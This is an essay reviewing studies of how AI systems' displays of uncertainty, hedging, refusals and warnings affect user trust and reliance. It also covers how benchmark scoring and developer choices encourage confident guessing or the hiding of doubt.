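Learning that a system's confidence is inaccurate can also make people doubt its answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments in which a total of 252 people identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with an AI's help. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

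In the first experiment, people received no feedback. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was too high. People trusted the overconfident, calibrated and underconfident AIs about equally, but they adopted the overconfident AI's advice 70% of the time, the calibrated AI's 57%, and the underconfident AI's 40%. Calibrated advice raised their accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for overconfident and 6.5 for underconfident advice.

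In the second experiment, the researchers told people at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. People also learned after each of ten practice tasks whether they were right, and they were told how accurate the AI had been overall. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised its bias. But they also trusted its predictions less than people in the first experiment had, although the predictions were just as accurate, which is close to trust erosion. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without feedback.

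The result for the underconfident AI is stranger, because people had learned that it was better than it claimed. In the dots experiment, the same discovery increased baseline trust. But Jingshu Li and colleagues gave people only ten practice tasks, compared with 50 trials in the dots experiment. They also called the AI "unconfident", which may have made it sound incompetent, and they can't separate the effect of that description from the effect of the feedback.

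Learning that the calibrated AI's confidence was accurate did not significantly increase people's trust in it or how much its advice helped them. Users may therefore not trust a system more when they discover that it is well calibrated.

### A week of use by gig drivers

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested displays of uncertainty with people whose income was at stake. In the study, 51 American drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash received a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. They were to use it for seven days within two weeks, and each evening they rated their trust in it and said whether they would keep using it.

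The basic version estimated earnings for each hour and for the week. A second version gave daily totals instead of weekly ones. A third gave ranges based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The last gave the same ranges in less personal wording, stating what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average" rather than what "you will earn".

| Measure | Basic | Daily totals | Ranges | Ranges and cautious wording |
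|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before use (1–5) | 3.34 | 3.63 | 4.18 | 3.37 |
| Daily trust during use (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.77 |
| Continued reliance from day to day | 32% | 60% | 50% | 59% |

The daily figures come from a statistical model that accounts for how drivers' earnings compared with the estimates. Before using the tool, drivers trusted it significantly more with ranges than without them. By the end of the week, trust did not differ significantly between the versions. Drivers' earnings mattered more than which version they used. On days when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated, they reported more trust and were about 21 points more likely to keep relying on it.

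Drivers who saw cautious wording trusted the tool less during the week than those who saw only ranges, but they were significantly more likely to keep relying on it than drivers with the basic version. One explanation is that the wording lowered their expectations, so they were less easily disappointed.

Small groups and dropout make this finding uncertain. Each version started with only about 13 drivers, and only 33 drivers in total completed all seven days. More drivers dropped out of the groups with the basic version and the plain ranges. Chen and colleagues counted a driver who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool. They also suggest that distrustful drivers in those two groups may have left instead of reporting low trust, which would make the remaining drivers look more trusting.

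Drivers could also easily excuse the tool's uncertainty because they know that demand and tips vary, but one driver lost trust because the low estimates seemed unrealistically low. This is hard to judge from a few shifts. If an accurate range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, about one hour in five should still fall outside it, so a driver who works seven hours has roughly a 79% chance of seeing at least one miss.

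### How users question answers in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of doubt in 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' next messages. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to take part. A language model labelled a user's message as "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed the answer, and "accepting" if they simply carried on.

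When users responded to a claim that could be checked, they questioned it 28.7% of the time. After answers with uncertain wording, the ratio of checking to accepting was only about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4% higher. For example, if users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 11 for every 100 when the answer sounded uncertain. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, uncertain wording went with slightly more checking but 14% less challenging, relative to accepting. Users may be less inclined to challenge an answer when its wording already shows that it could be wrong.

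These are correlations, so the wording may not have caused the difference. Chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would be more likely to check anyway. The researchers also couldn't see whether an answer was right, whether the user looked it up elsewhere, or why some users never replied. Someone who stopped using the chatbot after a bad answer would disappear from the data.

In these conversations, users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 points more likely to question the next one than users who had accepted it. Most of this gap arose because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, estimates of the change after a user questioned an answer ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of about 8 points, depending on the method. Users therefore don't seem to become much more suspicious after questioning one answer,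 although they may have doubts they don't express.

### When users never learn the outcome

People may have no idea whether a system deserves their trust if they never learn which answers were right. In four experiments on repeated conversations with AI advisers, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people learned how helpful an adviser was only when the researchers told them whether their own answers were right. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

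In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who receive no feedback judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. As in the earlier example of a symptom-checking app, such agreement is weak evidence unless the user knows the subject.

An uncertainty display can also affect which outcomes users discover. The system in the first calibration example marked 60 answers "90% confident" and got 45 right, and marked 40 answers "30% confident" and got 18 right. A user who checks every low-confidence answer and accepts the rest will see that 45% of the answers marked 30% were right, and conclude that the system is underconfident. They will miss the 15 errors among the answers marked 90%, and therefore the system's overconfidence, because the display gave them no reason to check those answers.

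### When users stop reading the warnings

Even an accurate warning can lose its effect if users see it too often. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings that a browser extension adds to chatbot conversations, cites research on security software in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and followed them less often. Researchers call this habituation, or warning fatigue. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI disclaimers are especially likely to cause it because many products repeat them regardless of the topic, the system's confidence or the risk.

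Fogg's formula suggests that the competence penalty shrinks as fewer users notice the label. In the earlier example, 90% of users noticed a prominent label, and the chatbot's average rating fell by 0.45 points. If only 10% still notice it after three months, the loss shrinks to 0.05 points, but nine users in ten now miss the warning and lose its protection. A developer who saw only the improved ratings might think that users had learned to understand the labels.

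Users may also keep reading a warning but start to interpret it differently. *The Transparency Trap* suggests that people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty or self-awareness instead of a reason for caution. In that case, the warning could make the system seem more honest while doing little to reduce overreliance.

Frequent hedging in the answers themselves could cause the same problem. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, their software identified uncertain wording in 62% of answers from the chatbot Grok. The software made some mistakes, and a phrase such as "may be" isn't always a warning. But if most answers sound uncertain, the wording can't help users find the few that most need checking. *Safety Nudges* recommends limiting redundant warnings and giving priority to serious concerns. It also calls for longer studies of whether this keeps people's attention after the novelty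 wears off.

### Whether the early penalty is repaid

Showing uncertainty can make a system seem less competent at first. When people see outcomes, this effect seems more likely to fade than to turn into greater trust than the system would have had without the display. In the speed-dating experiment, a known record had far more influence than stated confidence, and the gig drivers ended the week with similar trust in every version of the tool.

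The best evidence that admitting uncertainty helps trust later comes from the study of military and civilian teams and Batteux and colleagues' vaccine experiment. In both, sources that had admitted uncertainty kept more trust after mistakes. In the betting game, confident errors were especially damaging to trust. However, everyone in that game saw confidence figures, so it can't show whether people would have trusted the AI more or less without them. The dots, speed-dating and photograph experiments have the same limitation. The gig-driver study did include a version without ranges, but it was small and lasted only a week.

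Researchers still need to compare the same chatbot with and without a calibrated uncertainty display over several months of ordinary use. They would have to assign people to the two versions at random, ask about competence and honesty separately, and record which right and wrong answers people accepted. They would also need to count people who stopped using the chatbot, since leaving them out could make the less trusted version look better. Ideally, they would compare topics where users soon learn whether an answer was right, such as coding, with topics where users rarely do, such as medicine.

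Such a study would need final ratings from about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting difference as small as the 0.15 points in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

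## Showing, hiding or withholding: how developers respond to the credibility cost

A developer who fears that "30% confident" will make a chatbot look incompetent can show the figure anyway, hide it, or have the chatbot withhold the answer. They can also try to remove the doubt, for instance by having the chatbot ask the user for more information. Commercial pressure affects this choice. So do the tests and ratings developers use to improve their models, because those measures tend to reward answers that sound sure.

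### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this scoring a guess can only help. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined worked this way. The tenth gave some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a passable answer containing made-up facts.

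OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last three rows of the table are derived from the article's figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
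| Score per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions if each error loses a point | −4 | −51 |

The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but a user who accepts its answers will be wrong three times out of four. If each error subtracts a point, the newer model scores much higher, though a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

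Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects to score:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering gains points on average only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence compared with all the tests that reward guessing.

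Their argument shows that guessing is the best way to score well, but not how much of a chatbot's overconfidence comes from developers pursuing those scores. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released the newer model even though that model got fewer answers right on this test.

Human ratings can push models in the same direction. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which studied older chatbots, found that the preferences in such data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on them would learn to leave out hedges. The newer model's many refusals show that developers can now produce a model that often admits ignorance, at least on factual questions.

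OpenAI says that under its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. The 26% error rate shows that a model can still fall well short of this policy.

### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that consumer AI companies have little commercial reason to follow such a policy and that their business incentives work against reducing made-up answers, partly because estimating uncertainty takes extra computing power and users want confident answers. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports Xing's prediction that if ChatGPT said it didn't know 30% of the time, users "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025)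 also says that AI makers have put speed and scale ahead of reducing such errors.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don't know'* suggests that refusals might instead make people trust the remaining answers more, though some users would see the refusals as failures. Both are plausible predictions about what people will do over weeks or months.

The experiments on uncertainty displays give Xing's prediction little support, but they don't refute it. Display format had no significant effect on whether Warren and colleagues' participants expected to use the chatbot, and the gig drivers did not abandon their tool more often when its wording was cautious. However, both systems always gave an answer, and a refusal is probably more annoying than a warning because it gives the user nothing to work with.

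The 30% figure is also hard to interpret unless we know which questions the chatbot declines. Users might accept frequent refusals on obscure facts but leave a chatbot that refused 30% of requests for recipes. A company could test how refusals affect whether users stay by randomly giving them versions that decline more or less often and counting how many in each group are still active months later. It would also need to count the people who leave after a confident mistake, since guessing can drive users away too.

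### Declining instead of hedging

Declining to answer keeps users from accepting a chatbot's wrong answers, but it also deprives them of some right ones. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, which compared hedged answers with no AI, allows a rough estimate of when declining is worthwhile. The table shows how often participants themselves answered correctly. The figures for participants without AI follow from their overall accuracy and how often their answers happened to match the AI's.

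| | AI answer opening with "I'm not sure" or similar | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 89.2% | 82.6% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 52.0% | 65.8% |

A hedged answer helped by 6.6 points when it was right and hurt by 13.8 when it was wrong. By these figures, users do better with no answer once more than about a third of hedged answers are wrong. Answers with an accurate confidence of 30% are wrong 70% of the time, so the chatbot should withhold them.

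This estimate assumes that after a refusal, people will work as hard as the group without AI did, and that group searched the internet for nearly all the questions. Someone whose chatbot refuses to answer may have no time to search, or may ask a less cautious chatbot. The estimate also comes from only eight yes-or-no questions, and people may respond differently when they can't guess between two options.

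A chatbot can leave out only the detail it is unsure of instead of refusing to answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it says that someone's birthday is "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. A chatbot that is unsure of a drug dose could still explain what the drug does and where to find the dose.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can reduce its uncertainty by asking a question when the user has the missing information. For example, it can ask whether a patient has just started labetalol or has taken it for months. But if the chatbot has learned too little about the drug, the user's answer won't help.

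*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect what people do with the AI's answer. The 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of the three decisions, the assistant's advice failed to meet one of the user's stated requirements. For example, one user needed a lock installed within a week, but the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive.

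| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound advice unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty advice unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people accept more of both kinds of advice, which is the opposite of losing trust. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the advice matched people's preferences when the assistant had asked about them, while the other group received options chosen at random. But a better match did not make up for a missed deadline.

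People were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in one it had not (43%). Perhaps someone who has just discussed installation assumes the assistant has dealt with every aspect of it. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied but did not change their general trust in the assistant.

Zheng and colleagues tested questions about preferences, which don't necessarily suggest that the assistant is unsure of its facts. A question such as "Is this a starting dose or a long-term dose?" might make people more careful because it reveals a gap in what the assistant knows. Even so, a developer who uses questions to reduce uncertainty should show any that remains, since users may assume their answers have resolved it all.

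### Explaining the doubt

A chatbot that can't remove its uncertainty can explain the cause, so that the user knows what to check. In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) devotes a chapter to explaining uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun also distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *useful* ones, which help people achieve their aims, and *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its output.

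An explanation of doubt can easily be plausible without being faithful to the real cause of the doubt. A model's explanation might cite disagreement among its sources when the model hasn't learned the answer, and the user would then waste time looking for a dispute. The imaginary "disagreement in the math world" in Warren and colleagues' physics example could mislead users in this way.

A developer can test a chatbot's stated reason for being unsure by removing that reason. If the chatbot says two documents conflict, its confidence should rise when the developer takes one of them away. If its confidence doesn't change, the conflict was probably not the cause. Sun warns that an unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails.

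### Showing detail only on request

Explanations take up space and attention, so a developer may prefer to show them only to people who ask. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, developed this idea using the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative people's writing was. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured individual words to show how each affected the rating.

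Before using the program, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate than the plain gauge. After trying both, the 74 participants were evenly split over which they preferred. Some found the colours distracting. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the wider context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same word-by-word model.

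The colours also revealed mistakes. One participant stopped believing in the program after it marked "isolated", the most negative word in their text, as unimportant. The plain gauge would have kept that person's trust by hiding a real weakness. But the colours could also reduce trust that the program deserved. Some people objected when it treated "I" as slightly negative, although research has linked frequent use of the word to low mood.

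Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the coloured words only after pressing a button. Based on the interviews, they proposed progressive disclosure, in which a program starts with a simple result and reveals more each time the user asks. It might first give a one-sentence explanation, then the most important words, and then the rest. Springer and Whittaker did not test the full design, and their program explained a mood rating instead of showing confidence in a factual answer.

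People who present uncertain figures to others face a similar choice. In *Somewhere Around That Number*, Borghouts, Gordon and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 people who used spreadsheets for work such as accounting and engineering. The interviewees often simplified complicated uncertainty for the managers or clients who would make the decision. Borghouts and colleagues note that hiding uncertainty can make a figure seem more precise than it is, while too much detail can overwhelm people.

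For a chatbot, a sensible compromise is to keep the warning visible and put only the explanation behind a button. If the warning itself is behind the button, people who don't suspect an error may never see it, much as many people in *Chat but Verify* ignored the optional checking button.

### Suppressing uncertainty in an explanation

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested a way to make explanations depend less on doubtful information. The system in the study predicted a wine's quality score from five chemical measurements, such as alcohol content, and explained the score by showing how many points each measurement added or subtracted. Two of the measurements were uncertain, as they might be with an imprecise instrument.

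The explanation came from a simple model that imitated the real one for wines similar to the one in question. It gave each measurement a weight, and the computer chose the weights by making this total as small as possible:

mismatch with the real model + λ × Σ (uncertainty of measurement × its weight)²

The second part is a penalty for giving a large weight to an uncertain measurement. Raising the setting λ strengthens the penalty, so the explanation gives less credit to the uncertain measurements and more to the others. In one example, alcohol's contribution fell from 2.5 points to 1.3, and the contribution of sulphites, a preservative, rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

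Wang and colleagues analysed results from 131 people, who had to accept wines scoring above 50 and reject the rest. Each person judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system. All versions showed how uncertain the measurements and the predicted score were, so the study tested the effect of extra uncertainty figures in the explanation.

| | Ordinary explanation | Uncertainty shown | Uncertainty suppressed | Suppressed, with the remainder shown |
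|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (−3 to 3) | 1.35 | No significant change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Time per wine | 15.3 seconds | 18.3 seconds | No significant change | No significant change |

Suppression raised trust and improved decisions, while showing the uncertainty mainly slowed people down. But every prediction in the experiment was on the correct side of 50, so someone who always followed the system would have made all 15 decisions correctly. Anything that increased agreement with the system could therefore only improve decisions. Wang and colleagues expect that suppression would also lead people to trust wrong predictions.

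One result suggests that suppression did not make people overconfident. They gave a margin of error with each estimate of a wine's score. With the ordinary explanation, their margins were about 21% wider than the system's original margin, while with suppression they were about 3% narrower, nearly matching it.

The interviews showed that people can also misuse uncertainty figures. One participant thought a wine's low vinegar taint should count in its favour, but the system gave it −0.1 points, with a margin of 1.0. She thought the margin allowed her to raise the score by a full point. The display made her more confident in her own belief, although it should have made her doubt the exact score.

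In this experiment, suppression changed only the explanation, and the prediction still depended on the doubtful alcohol reading as much as before. In simulations, Wang and colleagues also trained the prediction model itself to depend less on uncertain measurements, so an error in a reading has less effect on both the score and its explanation.

### When to interrupt with a warning

Warnings take up users' time and sometimes bring little benefit. In *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications* (2006), Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues tested a phone program that filled in web forms with the user's name, address and other details. It could mark each field green, yellow or red to show how likely the entry was to be right. Eighteen students each checked 20 forms for mistakes.

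When a form contained two mistakes, people took an average of 6.7 seconds to check it with colours and 6.3 seconds without. They made errors in checking 12% of those forms with colours and 11% without. The time differences were not significant and the error rates were almost identical, so neither is good evidence of harm. But the colours clearly failed to help, and only five of the 18 students preferred to have them.

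The colours were also a poor guide to which fields were wrong. Across all the coloured forms, 5 of 18 red fields were wrong, as were 5 of 18 yellow ones and 5 of 41 green ones. A red field was therefore no more likely to be wrong than a yellow one, and a student who ignored the green fields would have missed a third of the mistakes. Students did worst on a form with one mistake in a red field and one in a green field, which six of the 18 got wrong. Rukzio and colleagues noticed that some found the red mistake but missed the green one. Perhaps green reassured them, or perhaps they stopped looking after finding the first mistake. Only two students got the form wrong when both mistakes were in green fields.

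A developer can use a simple rule to decide when a warning is worth the time it takes. The chatbot should warn when:

probability of error × loss from an unnoticed error > cost of checking

For example, a programmer might lose 50 minutes to an unnoticed mistake in a chatbot's code but need only five minutes to check the code. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of error is above 5/50, or 10%. Checking 100 answers takes 500 minutes, which saves 1,000 minutes if 20 of them are wrong but only 200 if four are.

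The rule assumes that the programmer checks when warned, would not have checked otherwise, and always finds the mistake. It also treats the warning itself as free. A fuller version relaxes some of these assumptions:

*p* > (*c* + *k*/*h*) / (*d* × *L*)

Here *p* is the probability of error, *c* is the time checking takes, and *L* is the loss from an unnoticed error. The share of errors that checking finds is *d*, the share of users who heed the warning is *h*, and *k* is the harm each warning does by reducing attention and credibility. Suppose checking finds 80% of errors, half of users heed the warning, and each warning does as much harm as losing a minute. The threshold then rises from 10% to (5 + 2)/(0.8 × 50), or 17.5%.

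The loss of credibility from a warning is hard to express in minutes, but including it shows why developers shouldn't have a system warn about every small doubt. The rule also requires accurate probabilities. In the first calibration example, the system got 25% of its "90% confident" answers wrong. Based on its stated confidence, it would put the programmer's risk at 10% and give no warning, even though the true risk was well above either threshold.

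The chatbot may also lack information about how much the user could lose. A student writing an essay and a patient about to take a pill can ask the same question about labetalol. For the patient, the possible loss is so large that almost any doubt justifies a check. The rule would therefore require a warning on every medical answer, but users would soon stop noticing the warnings. A better response is to make checking faster. If a link to the right page of a reference book cuts the programmer's or patient's check from five minutes to one, checking becomes worthwhile at much lower risks, and users are more likely to do it.

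### Hiding a true doubt

Reducing uncertainty makes an answer more likely to be right or less dependent on doubtful information, but concealing it changes only what the user knows. A chatbot that looks up a drug dose before answering has reduced its uncertainty, while a developer who deletes "30% confident" from its answer has concealed it. Wang and colleagues' suppressed explanations fall between the two. They made the system look more certain without changing its predictions, but users knew which measurements were uncertain and could switch back to the original explanation.

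A developer might defend hiding uncertainty by arguing that some users do worse when they know about it. Lim and Dey found that displaying low certainty was harmful when an application had behaved appropriately. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user alone is right 60% of the time, a user who stops using the chatbot because of its warnings gets 30 fewer right answers per 100 questions. In the wine experiment, people who find uncertainty especially hard to tolerate made estimates further from the system's when the explanation showed its uncertainty.

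This defence assumes that the developer knows what is good for the user, but the user bears the loss if the answer is wrong and usually knows more about what is at stake. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it gains from keeping a user whether or not the user benefits. Most people in Warren and colleagues' survey wanted to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Hiding the doubt overrides that wish and keeps their trust by giving a false impression. If users respond badly to warnings, the developer can try to target or word them better before hiding them.

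Leaving out a doubt is easier to justify when knowing about it would not change what a sensible user does. If checking would take more effort than the expected loss warrants, the user gains little from a warning. But when checking is worthwhile, hiding the doubt protects the product's reputation and leaves the user worse off.

A developer may also have good reason to omit a confidence signal that barely separates right answers from wrong ones, because it could mislead users about individual answers. Users would still need to know how often the system is wrong overall. For users who simply dislike seeing uncertainty, the developer can offer a setting that hides minor doubts and is labeled as doing so.
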